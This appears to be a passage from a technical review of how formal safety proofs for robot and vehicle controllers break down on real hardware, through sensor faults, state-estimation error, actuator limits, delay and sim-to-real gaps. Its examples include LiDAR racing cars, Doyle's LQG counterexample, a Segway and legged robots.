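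The best evidence that this caused most of the crashes is that, with the covering in place, crashes across all twelve networks fell from 48 to 11, while the car, the networks and the hallway's dimensions stayed the same. Ivanov and colleagues also checked the LiDAR on a parked car and found that over 90% of the rays that weren't reflected came within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

Ivanov and colleagues also reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five random LiDAR rays around the corner. Four networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs. On the real car, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. Since the simulations used the original equations of motion, the missing rays alone were enough to cause crashes. This doesn't show that the equations were accurate, and the proof included no error bound for them. The researchers attribute the crashes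 in the covered hallway to LiDAR faults that they could not eliminate.

Missing rays are hard to cover with a larger disturbance set, because the set would have to allow any reading between the true distance and 5 m. If all 21 rays could fail at every step, the network might get no useful readings, and no controller could be proved safe. Allowing at most five failures per scan is more realistic, but there are 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21, and a 7 s run has about 70 scans.

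### Retraining and a learned fault model

Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a network to tolerate the missing rays but failed, even with common techniques such as random starting positions and added measurement noise. A missing ray changes the network's input far more than ordinary noise does. They suggested trying other architectures, including recurrent networks, which carry information from earlier scans and so might recognise a sudden opening as a fault.

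Some later work aimed to reduce the computation needed for the proof. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues split the track into segments, such as straights and turns, each with its own controller and proof. This makes longer tracks manageable but does not by itself correct a wrong sensor model.

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no proof with a statistical estimate. They recorded how close each run came to violating the specification and estimated the risk from the distribution of these margins, considering the worst runs as well as the average. They also bounded how much the risk can grow when the controller moves to a different system. For a real system that may not fit the model's equations at all, the bound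 has to be estimated from runs of both the model and the real system, so the real car has to be driven before anything can be certified about it.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) responded most directly in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, by including the LiDAR faults in the proof. Using scans from 115 of the real runs, they marked each ray whose reading differed from the geometric model by more than a threshold. They trained a network to predict which rays would fail from the car's position and heading and the ideal scan, and set those rays to maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, turns a faulty scan back into something close to the ideal one before the controller receives it.

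Waite and colleagues verified that, with both networks in the loop, one of the original controllers, the second TD3 network with 64 neurons, takes the corner safely from the same 20 cm strip. The proof needed 8,236 slices, compared with 40 in the original. Each slice took three hours on average, for a total of nearly three years of processor time.

The new proof also assumes that the fault model is right. The version used in the proof predicted the whole scan correctly 87% of the time, but this was measured on its training data because Waite and colleagues had too few runs to set any aside for testing. To check the model further, they simulated four controllers with it and without the denoiser. The controllers were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of simulated runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of real runs. Simulation with the fault model overestimated the safety of all four, most of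 all the one that crashed in every real run.

This error had little effect on steering on average, but at worst the modelled and real scans led to steering commands 30° apart, the controller's entire range. The proof doesn't bound the error. Waite and colleagues left bounding it and testing on hardware to future work, so the study doesn't establish whether the repaired controller would crash less often.

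### Other transfer failures

A crash on hardware counts as a failed guarantee only for the ten verified racing-car networks, because each had a formal proof. The two unverified networks crashed in 13 of their 40 runs, but they had only been trained in simulation.

Teams in the safe robot learning competition at IROS 2022, a robotics conference, also tested their drone controllers only in simulation. The controllers had to fly a palm-sized quadrotor through a series of gates, and the organisers then flew each of the three finalists' controllers ten times on a real drone. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the controllers transferred effectively, especially in safety, and that the losses were mainly in speed. One team's flights took 10 to 11.5 s in the hardest simulated setting and about 21 s on hardware, most likely because of delays in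 computing and sending commands, as the simulator had set no limit on computing time.

Newer work in the same class also transfers fairly well. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a learned controller flew on a physical quadrotor without further training and never entered an obstacle's boundary, though there were a tenth as many physical tests as simulated ones. In earlier tests on a second, more detailed simulator, it had entered a boundary by up to 97 mm.

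*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also belongs with simulated testing, despite its title. Fremont, Kim and colleagues specified driving scenarios formally, used simulation to choose which to run, and then ran those with a real autonomous vehicle on a test track. The formal specification defines the tests precisely but proves nothing about untested runs.

The remaining class, statistical certification in simulation, turns many simulated runs into a bound on real performance by adding an allowance for the sim-to-real gap. As *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out, the certificate is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and a cautious assumption makes the certificate less informative. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the gap that holds with a stated confidence.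 By contrast, in the method Tangri and Calliess (2026) present in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, a poor simulator increases the real data needed but does not weaken the guarantee. They tested it with deliberately miscalibrated simulators. Documented hardware failures of such certificates are hard to find, perhaps because much of this work is recent.

In two further cases, a false premise can be found before any hardware is involved. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) studies safety filters, which correct a command if it would take the machine out of its safe region. A typical filter limits how fast a barrier function b may fall. In the simplest case, b changes at the rate A(x) + B(x)u, and the filter picks a command u that keeps this rate high enough. Where B(x) is zero, u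 has no effect on the rate, and the filter lets any command through. The usual designs assume that B(x) is never zero. Brunke and colleagues found that engineers often overlook this assumption and that the machine can then violate its constraints. The failure occurs after a formal proof, but the fault is in the mathematics and would show up even in a perfect simulator.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a simulated highway car avoids collisions on trips of any length, even if its braking force and reaction time vary. They then found that the written specification of the task was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. After they tried to reconcile the two, they still found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems in the simulator, so there was a gap between the proof and the simulator even without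 a physical car.

### Estimating how often guarantees fail

Among these studies, the racing car is the only clear case in which formally verified controllers crashed on hardware. Cleaveland and colleagues cited the same study as an example of a verified controller performing poorly in the real world. Two of them, Ivanov and Pappas, had helped write it.

A failure rate can't be estimated from this single case, because nobody knows how many verified controllers have run on hardware. The published tests may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 20% of verified controllers crash in their first hardware test, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. Then only about 2.4% of published tests would be failures. Publication bias could also make failures look more common than they are. Ivanov and colleagues set out to measure the sim-to-real gap, and a study with that aim is easier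 to publish if it finds one.

Some failures may go unrecorded because nobody measured the relevant quantity. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that still places objects accurately on hardware but exceeds its force limits. This would be counted as a good transfer in a study that reports only successful placements.

Small samples leave a wide range of possible failure rates even when every run succeeds. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) reports two hardware experiments with a neural safety filter, one in a hallway and one in a forest, and the robot avoided collision in both. If the filter failed in three quarters of such experiments, two successes out of two would still happen about 6% of the time. The best result for any racing-car network was ten safe runs out of ten, which rules out crash rates above 26% at 95% confidence.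 Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a crash. One of the competition's finalists collided in 2% of its own simulated runs, and at that rate ten real flights would all avoid collision about 82% of the time.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which the racing-car runs were not. All 240 used the same type of sensor and the same hallway, and the ten proofs shared one sensor model. The error in that model affected every proof, so the ten failed guarantees amount to little more than one observation of how often such a premise fails. A hallway with matt walls might have produced hardly any crashes, even with the same proofs and the same unrealistic assumption about the LiDAR.

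## State estimation error in LQG control and on a Segway

The racing car's network steered directly from LiDAR readings. Many controllers instead rely on an estimator, also called an observer, which turns sensor readings into an estimate x̂ of the state. The controller then acts on x̂ as if it were the true state x. A drone needs an estimator because its camera doesn't measure velocity, which the software has to infer from successive images. Control from readings or estimates is called output feedback. A guarantee proved for a controller that receives x can fail completely when the same controller receives x̂, even if the estimator is the best one possible for the modelled plant.

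### Doyle's counterexample

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard optimal controller for a linear plant. It minimises a running cost that penalises the squared state and the squared command, and it needs the full state. Its loop tolerates large errors in the plant model. Postlethwaite (2000) lists the continuous-time guarantees in an archived email, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*. In each command channel, the loop stays stable if the actuator is stronger than modelled by any factor, or up to 50% weaker, or if it shifts the phase of the command by up to 60°.

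The Kalman filter is the matching optimal estimator. It runs a copy of the plant model alongside the plant, compares the predicted reading with the real one, and corrects the estimate by a fixed gain times the difference. An LQR that acts on a Kalman filter's estimate is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. Engineers can design the regulator and the filter separately, and the combination is still optimal if the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the combination has no guaranteed margins.

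Doyle's proof is an example with two states and one sensor:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The factor m is the actuator's strength, which the design assumes is 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where a larger q gives tighter control. The parameter σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbance w relative to that of the sensor noise v. The optimal command is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter adds d(y − x̂₁) to the rates of both estimates, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

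If the controller receives the true state, the loop is stable for every m above 2/f. With the filter in the loop, stability requires at least that

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

According to the first condition, m has to stay below 1 + 1/(df). Since f and d both grow without limit as q and σ grow, the upper margin can be as small as one likes. The full stability test for this loop gives the following ranges:

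| q and σ | f and d | Stable m, true state | Stable m, Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | above 0.5 | 0.924 to 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.24 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 9,600 | 100 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

In the last row, an actuator 0.02% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. If the same feedback gain used the true state instead of an estimate, the loop would stay stable even with an actuator a thousand times too strong. With the estimate, even the most cautious weights leave an upper margin of only 6.25%.

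The cause is the copy of the plant model inside the filter. If m = 1, the command u moves the estimate and the true state equally, so it cancels out of the equation for the estimation error e = x̂ − x. Otherwise, the derivative of the second component of e gains a term (1 − m)u, so the command disturbs the estimate, which then determines the next command. A separate analysis of the filter assumes m = 1 and therefore omits this feedback loop.

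Not every LQG design is this fragile. In Doyle's example the same disturbance enters both states, which is unusual. Doyle suggested designing the filter with fictitious extra noise, which works for this plant if the assumed noise enters only where the command does. As the intensity of this noise grows, the stable range of m approaches the range for feedback of the true state. The example still shows that each LQG design needs its own robustness test.

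### State and error as one joint state

A proof about output feedback can avoid this problem by tracking the state x and the estimation error e as a pair (x, e). For a neural loop, the analysis starts from a set of these pairs. Each pair, together with a sensor error v within its bound, gives a reading h(x) + v and an estimate x + e. The analysis then encloses the commands with linear bounds like those used for the quadrotor's network, and substitutes these bounds into both the plant equation and the error equation to enclose the next set of pairs.

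A loop with one state shows what the pairing achieves. The plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) and the command is half the estimate with its sign reversed:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5(x(k) + e(k)) = 0.5x(k) − 0.5e(k)

Suppose |e| ≤ 0.2 at every step. If |x| ≤ 0.2, the next state has magnitude at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the range ±0.2 is invariant. A constant error of −0.2 drives x toward 0.2, so no smaller bound holds.

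This calculation lets e take any value within ±0.2 at each step, whatever x is and whatever e was before. That is sound, but it discards information. Suppose the error comes from the observer

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + 0.5(y(k) − x̂(k)), with y = x + v and |v| ≤ 0.2

The error then obeys e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + 0.5v(k), which also keeps it within ±0.2. Bounding x and e separately gives limits of ±0.4 for the estimate x + e and ±0.2 for the command. Analyzing them jointly gives tighter limits. With u = −0.5x̂, the observer equation reduces to x̂(k+1) = 0.5(x(k) + v(k)), so after the first step the estimate stays within ±0.2 and the command within ±0.1. For an actuator with a limit of ±0.15, only the joint analysis proves that the command stays within the limit from then on.

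The separate analysis also fails to show convergence. If the sensor is perfect and only the initial guess is wrong, e halves at every step. From x = 0 and e = 0.2, the state moves to −0.1, stays there for one more step, and then returns towards 0. An analysis that treats the error as unrelated would have to allow deviations of up to 0.2 forever.

As in Doyle's example, an actuator of strength m also adds (1 − m)u to this error equation. An analysis of the pair can include this term, but a bound on e derived from sensor noise alone omits it.

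### The margin in a measurement-robust barrier function

The safety filters that Brunke and colleagues studied face the same difficulty. Let the safe set contain the states with b(x) ≥ 0, where b again changes at the rate A(x) + B(x)u. The function b is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some command u satisfies

A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, b may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the state can't leave. The filter picks the command closest to the desired one that satisfies the inequality.

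If the filter has only x̂, it checks the inequality at the wrong state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive the extra margin that this requires. They assume that the estimate is within ε of the true state and that A, B and α(b) are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that each changes by at most a constant (L_A, L_B or L_α) times the distance between two states. Moving from x̂ to x can therefore lower A by at most εL_A, lower α(b) by at most εL_α, and lower Bu by at most εL_B‖u‖. The inequality holds at the true state if the command satisfies a stricter one at the estimate:

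A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖) ≥ −α(b(x̂))

A cart with directly commanded speed approaches a wall at x = 2 m, with b = 2 − x and α(b) = b. The ordinary filter limits the speed in m/s to the estimated distance to the wall in metres, 2 − x̂. If the estimate lags the true position by 0.4 m, a cart commanded to move at 1 m/s hits the wall at 0.4 m/s. L_A and L_B are 0 and L_α is 1, so with ε = 0.4 the stricter filter limits the speed to 1.6 − x̂. With the same lag, this limit equals 2 − x, so the cart never reaches the wall. When the estimate is exact, however, the stricter filter keeps the cart from going beyond 1.6 m.

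The term with ‖u‖ can make the condition impossible to meet. When ‖B(x̂)‖ is smaller than εL_B, a stronger command raises the required margin faster than it raises the rate of change of b. The condition can then be met only if it holds with u = 0. Engineers often add a slack variable so that the filter always returns a command, but that command may not satisfy the safety condition.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. An estimator trained on 800 images inferred the vehicle's position and pitch from a virtual camera. The Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside under the robust filter, which assumed an estimation error of at most ε = 0.2. It stayed inside even though the largest reported error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the bound the theorem assumes. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025)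 also found in simulation that an ordinary barrier function violates its constraint when the estimate lies deeper inside the safe set than the true state.

### The Segway experiments

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the method on a real Segway, a modified Ninebot E+. Its four states are position, forward velocity, pitch and pitch rate. Wheel encoders and an inertial measurement unit supplied estimates of velocity, pitch and pitch rate, which the researchers considered highly accurate. The position estimate came from an Intel RealSense T265 stereo camera, whose software builds a map and locates the camera in it. An OptiTrack motion-capture system provided the reference position. Cosner and colleagues used these data to choose ε = 0.4 m as an upper bound on the estimation error.

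The Segway had to stay below x = 2 m while its driver asked for the maximum speed of 1 m/s. The function b = 2 − x isn't enough by itself, because a Segway has to lean back to brake, and it leans back by first rolling its wheels forward, so near the limit there may be no safe command. The filter therefore predicted the Segway's motion over the next second if a backup controller, an LQR, took over and brought it to rest upright. It allowed only commands for which this predicted motion stayed within 2 m. The filter ran 250 times a second.

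| Test | Without the margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, estimate 0.4 m short | true position leaves the safe set at 3 s | stays safe |
| Hardware, camera estimate | true position leaves the safe set at 6.7 s | stays safe |

In the hardware run without the margin, the estimated position stayed within the limit throughout, so the run would have looked safe from the controller's data alone.

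The two hardware runs isolate the effect of the margin well because they used the same task and platform. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee as a whole, since the theorem needs several bounds that nobody proved. The 0.4 m bound is a judgement from recorded data. Some of the Lipschitz constants are the largest slopes found at sampled states, so the true constants can be larger. The theorem also treats the estimate as a function of the current measurement, but a camera system that adds up its own motion can drift. Its error at a given position may then depend on the route and the time taken to get there, and a bound from short trials might fail on a long one. The equations also omit wind, slope and error in the Segway's mass.

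### Camera estimators near their training data

Where does a number like 0.4 m come from when the estimator is a neural network? Machine-learning results usually concern the average error, whereas a guarantee needs the worst case. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derived a worst-case bound for a linear plant with known equations and a camera. They assume that within a radius r of each training position, the error changes by at most S metres per metre of distance. If the error at the training positions is at most R, then

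error ≤ R + S × (distance to the nearest training position)

There is no bound on the estimation error beyond the radius r. For example, a network trained on images from the middle of a lane may return any position for an image taken from the side of the road.

The difficulty is that the estimation error itself moves the vehicle away from the training data. Let D be the distance from the data that the vehicle would reach with perfect estimates, and let G be the number of metres of deviation that the controller produces per metre of error:

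distance ≤ D + G × error

Combining the two inequalities gives

error ≤ (R + SD)/(1 − SG)

provided that SG is below 1 and the resulting distance is at most r. (The paper prints D instead of SD, which is valid only if S is at most 1.) For example, take R = 0.05 m, S = 0.2, D = 0.2 m and r = 1 m. With G = 2, the error is at most 0.15 m and the vehicle stays within 0.5 m of its training data. With G = 4, the formula gives an error of 0.45 m and a distance of 2 m, which is outside the radius where the slope bound holds, so nothing follows. The largest permissible G is 3.2. A controller that reacts less to its camera can therefore get a guarantee from the same network when a more aggressive one can't.

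Dean, Matni and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, where a vehicle had to follow a fixed path using dashboard images. One estimator was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Another matched the current view against roughly 200 reference images. Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the limit on G stayed close to the training data. The LQG controllers and those designed for worst-case noise of a fixed size drifted away from it until the estimates failed.

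In the model of learning error that Dean, Taylor and colleagues use for barrier functions, part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training points, so halving that part takes four times as many points. The error that a barrier function can tolerate also differs from state to state, so they recommend collecting the most data where the tolerance is smallest.

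Engineers also have to estimate the slope S from samples. Dean, Matni and colleagues show how to add a margin to the largest slope observed, but the margin depends on another unknown smoothness constant. Their basic model also assumes that the position determines the image. Glare or fresh snow can change the image at a position where the network had thousands of training examples, and distance in the state space doesn't measure that change. Similarly, the racing car's LiDAR faults came from reflective surfaces rather than an unfamiliar position.

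### Verified neural controllers with neural observers

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained a neural controller and a neural observer together and verified the combined loop. They describe it as the first formal guarantee of this kind for general nonlinear plants. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function V of the joint state ξ = (x, e). V is zero when the plant is at its target with no estimation error, positive everywhere else in the verified region, and satisfies

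V(ξ(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(ξ(k))

for a constant κ between 0 and 1. Every run that starts in the region therefore stays there and converges to the target, while the estimate converges to the true state. During training, a cheap search looked for joint states that violate the condition. Afterwards the verifier α,β-CROWN checked the whole region, splitting it into smaller pieces wherever its bounds were too loose.

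One plant was a pendulum that had to balance upright. The observer received only the pendulum's angle, and the motor could supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The other was a quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to hold its height using six LiDAR rays. Verification took 94 s for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor. Verifying controllers that received the true state took 33 s and 1.1 hours, though in that case the quadrotor's task was to hover at a point. The joint state of the LiDAR quadrotor has eight dimensions, and Yang and colleagues name dimension as the main obstacle to verifying larger systems.

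The plant equations are x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and y(k) = h(x(k)), without a disturbance w or a sensor error v. Only the initial state and the initial estimate are uncertain. The LiDAR model is purely geometric, like the racing car's, and Yang and colleagues ran no hardware tests. The observer contains an exact copy of f, so a correct estimate stays correct, but only if the plant follows f. An error in the modeled mass would make the command disturb the estimate, as the wrong actuator strength does in Doyle's example.

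The strict decrease of V leaves room for some noise and model error. If together they add at most δ to V in one step, V eventually falls to about δ/κ or below, provided this level lies well inside the verified region. The plant then ends up near its target instead of converging to it. Applying this argument to a real machine would require a proved value of δ, which the published proofs don't give. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) keeps the same joint state and splits the region during training, as the verifier does.

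Some newer observers are designed to account for disturbances. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses an observer that estimates both the state and the disturbance for plants with external disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. A matrix inequality can certify such an observer, but solving it for a large network is extremely hard in practice. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) presents a method that learns the plant model, the observer and a certificate together. The certificate converts bounds on the disturbances into a bound on the estimation error, which is the ε that a robust safety filter needs. This error bound depends on how closely the learned model matches the plant.

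## Actuator lag, delay, saturation and rounding

Doyle's loop became unstable because the actuator was stronger than its model by a constant factor. An adaptive controller should cope with such an error because it adjusts its gains while it runs, and by about 1980 researchers had proved several such controllers stable for plants with unknown constants. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs rest on a premise that no physical plant satisfies, and that a small unmodeled lag, such as an actuator's, can make the loop unstable.

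### An adaptive controller with drifting gains

In the example that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, the controller is designed for a first-order plant and tries to make it behave like a reference model with output y_M:

plant: y′ = −y + 2u

reference model: y_M′ = −3y_M + 3r

Here r is the value that the output should follow. The command is u = k_r r + k_y y, and the two gains change in proportion to the error e = y − y_M:

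k_r′ = −re and k_y′ = −ye

With k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, the plant matches the reference model exactly. According to the stability theorem, the error tends to zero and every signal stays bounded, even though the designer doesn't know the plant's constants. But the designer has to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of first-order lags between command and output. In this example, the relative degree is assumed to be one.

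Rohrs and colleagues added a second-order lag, which raises the relative degree to three. Its response decays about fifteen times faster than the plant's, and it leaves steady commands unchanged, so most engineers would have omitted it from the model. Rohrs and colleagues then held r at 2 and added a small sine wave, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measured output.

At first the gains settle so that the output averages 2. Any pair with k_r + k_y = 0.5 achieves this, so a constant reference isn't enough to determine the right pair. The sine wave puts a ripple on the measured output. Since the reference model has no ripple, the same ripple appears in e, and the product ye contains the square of the ripple, which is never negative, so k_y falls on average. This would pull the output below 2, so k_r rises to compensate, and the two gains drift along the line k_r + k_y = 0.5 while the output looks normal.

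If the plant were first-order, the downward drift in k_y would be harmless, because every negative k_y gives a stable loop. With the extra lag, the loop is stable only while k_y stays above about −17. In the simulation, k_y drifted for several minutes before the loop became unstable. A weaker disturbance only delays the instability. Halving the ripple makes the drift four times slower.

Instability can also develop much faster. At 16.1 rad/s the plant's total phase lag reaches 180°, so corrections at that frequency arrive with the wrong sign. When the reference contained a sine wave at that frequency, the loop became unstable within 20 s. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 rad/s caused no instability in the same test.

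Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with Rohrs and colleagues' paper. A constant reference provides enough information to determine only one gain, and the controller was adjusting two. Adding a sufficiently large, slow sine wave to the reference would determine both. For cases where engineers can't choose the reference, Åström suggested monitoring how informative it is, and adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation when it isn't informative enough. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that an informative reference helps, but warned that the loop may still tolerate only an extremely small model error.

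Later work by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, also restricts the gains directly, using a projection algorithm to keep the adjustable gains within preset limits. It shows that the controller is then robust to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured. In the example above, a limit of −10 on k_y would stop the drift well short of −17. Choosing such a limit requires some knowledge of the unmodelled dynamics, but much less than a full model of them.

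### Rate limits and the Gripen crashes

The lag in that example is the same for small and large commands. A rate limit, the maximum speed at which an actuator can move, causes a lag that grows with the size of the command.

Suppose an aircraft's control surface can move at 40° per second and the command swings between −5° and +5° once a second. The command never changes faster than about 31° per second, so the surface keeps up. If the command swings between −20° and +20°, it changes at up to 126° per second. The surface then moves back and forth at its top speed, covers only ±10°, and trails the command by 60° of phase, or a sixth of a second. That lag equals the phase margin that an LQR guarantees. Doubling the command to ±40° increases the lag to about 76°, while the surface still covers only ±10°.

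Rate limits played a central part in two crashes of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter. A prototype crashed while landing at Linköping in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable in pitch, so its flight computer must continually move the control surfaces to keep it level. The pilot's stick commands move the same surfaces.

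When the combined commands exceed the rate limit, the surfaces lag and the aircraft responds late. The pilot sees too little response and moves the stick further, and by the time the surfaces catch up, the aircraft needs the opposite correction. The computer also reacts to the growing motion. Each swing leads to a larger command, which adds more lag. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the pilot's reactions would be reasonable if the surfaces kept up. As far as is publicly known, nobody had formally proved that the Gripen's loop was stable, but a proof that left out the rate limit would not have covered these flights.

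Saturation, a limit on the size of the command, is also most dangerous for an unstable plant. For example, without a limit, the controller u = −2x returns the plant x′ = x + u to 0 from any starting point. If u can't exceed 1 in magnitude, then at x = 1.1 even the strongest correction, u = −1, leaves x growing at 0.1 per second, so no controller can bring it back.

### Delay, sampling and jitter

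Even an actuator with no practical limit on speed or strength can destabilise a loop by acting on old information. Suppose a controller pushes x towards zero using a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −10x(t − τ)

Without delay, x shrinks by 63% every 0.1 s. With a delay of τ = π/20, or about 0.157 s, x = cos 10t satisfies the equation, so the loop can oscillate forever. The oscillation dies out if the delay is shorter and grows if it is longer.

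A digital controller behaves differently. It measures x every T seconds and holds its command until the next measurement, so x moves in a straight line between samples:

x(k+1) = (1 − 10T)x(k)

This loop is stable for any T below 0.2 s. At T = 0.18 s, the controller uses data up to 0.18 s old. A constant delay that long would make the loop unstable, but here each sample is 0.8 times the size of the last. The average age of the data does not reliably predict stability either. At T = 0.25 s, the average age is 0.125 s, well below the constant-delay limit of 0.157 s, but each sample is 1.5 times the size of the last and the loop is unstable. If the controller also needs one full period to compute its command, the limit on T falls from 0.2 to 0.1 s.

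Jitter is variation in timing from one step to the next. If the delay in the first equation can vary in any way below some bound, the loop is guaranteed to be stable only if that bound is below 0.15 s. The loop is stable at every constant delay up to 0.155 s, so engineers who test only constant delays could miss a varying delay in the same range that destabilises it.

### Timing and actuators in a reachability model

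A reachability model can include all these effects, but each one adds states or cases. For a delay of three steps, the last three commands become extra states, and the plant receives the oldest. Lag adds a state for the actuator's actual position, which gradually approaches the command. A rate limit means that this position moves towards the command by at most a fixed distance per step. In the quadrotor model that Everett and colleagues analysed, adding a simple lag to each of the three commands would increase the states from six to nine.

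Saturation replaces the command with the nearest value within the actuator's limits. Two ReLU neurons can express this exactly, so tools that bound ReLU networks can treat the actuator as another layer.

To cover jitter, the analysis assumes each command can arrive at any time within an interval and encloses the results for all arrival times in that interval. The arrival time then belongs to the disturbance set.

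Many models describe the plant only at the sampling instants, so a proof about such a model does not cover the time between them. For example, the sliding mass that Hu and colleagues studied is modeled in one-second steps. If it starts at position 0 with a velocity of 1 and a constant acceleration of −2, it reaches 0.25 after half a second and returns to 0 after one second. If the unsafe region begins at 0.2, a check at the sampling instants misses the violation.

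For this plant, the position strays from a straight line between two samples by at most |u|T²/8, so the proof can enlarge every computed set by that distance. With an acceleration of 2 and steps of 0.1 s, the distance is only 0.0025. More general tools compute a set that covers the whole interval between samples.

### Two walking robots before and after correction

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, measured actuator and timing errors on Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. To measure the delay, which their simulator had assumed to be zero, they sent a motor a pulse lasting one time step and timed how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 ms for the microcontroller that drives the motors and typically 15 to 19 ms for the onboard computer that runs the neural network.

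The motor model was also wrong. It assumed that torque is proportional to current, as in an ideal motor, but Minitaur's torque levelled off at high currents. Controllers that worked in simulation often left the real robot sinking to the floor or unable to lift its feet. Tan and colleagues replaced the proportional rule with a curve that levels off, and added the measured delays.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, had a harder robot to model. ANYmal is dog-sized and has a spring in each of its twelve actuators. They first tried an ideal actuator model, which delivers any torque instantly, and then a detailed physical model with several sources of delay, which they tuned by hand for more than a week. Finally, they trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its current velocity and position error, along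 with the values from 10 ms and 20 ms earlier. Collecting the training data took less than four minutes.

| Robot | Actuators and delay in the simulator | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | default motors, no delay | fell immediately |
| Minitaur | torque that levels off, measured delay | galloped at 1.18 m/s (1.34 m/s in simulation) |
| ANYmal | ideal actuator | fell before completing a step |
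| ANYmal | hand-tuned physical model | fell before completing a step |
| ANYmal | learned actuator network | ran at 1.5 m/s (1.58 m/s in simulation) |

On Minitaur, both corrections were necessary. Controllers trained without the better motor model or without the delay did not work on the robot.

These are strong results for transfer, but a proof would also need a bound on the remaining error, which neither study provides. The average error of ANYmal's actuator network was 0.74 N·m on data like its training data, compared with 3.55 N·m for the ideal actuator model. The network's average error rose to 0.97 N·m on data from the robot's learned gaits, where the controller had taken the robot into motions that the training data covered less well. These are averages, so the largest error could be far higher.

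A purpose-built actuator model can be a better choice than a learned one. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) compares a purpose-built model of hydraulic actuators with three types of neural network. The purpose-built model predicted the measured torques more accurately in all five experiments on the robot.

### Training over randomised parameters

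Both teams also used domain randomisation, training a controller in many versions of the simulator with randomly chosen parameters. Tan and colleagues varied ten parameters, including mass by up to 20% either way, delay from 0 to 40 ms and floor friction from 0.5 to 1.25. Training samples only some of the values in these ranges, whereas a proof covers every value in its disturbance set.

With ten parameters, the samples leave large gaps. Suppose a controller falls only when every parameter is in the worst tenth of its range, a combination that would occur in one episode in ten billion. Tan and colleagues trained each controller for seven million steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and even 100,000 episodes would almost certainly miss it. Training also rewards average performance, so a controller can score well despite falling in a few of the sampled cases. In simulated robustness tests,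 Tan and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, which doesn't reveal dangerous combinations.

Randomisation also can't vary an effect that the simulator lacks. Tan and colleagues trained one group of controllers in the uncorrected simulator with random pushes to the robot, but these controllers still performed poorly on hardware. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) describes a similar failure entirely in simulation. A robot using a policy trained to be robust, but on a motor model with torque proportional to current, tended to sink to the ground under a more accurate motor model.

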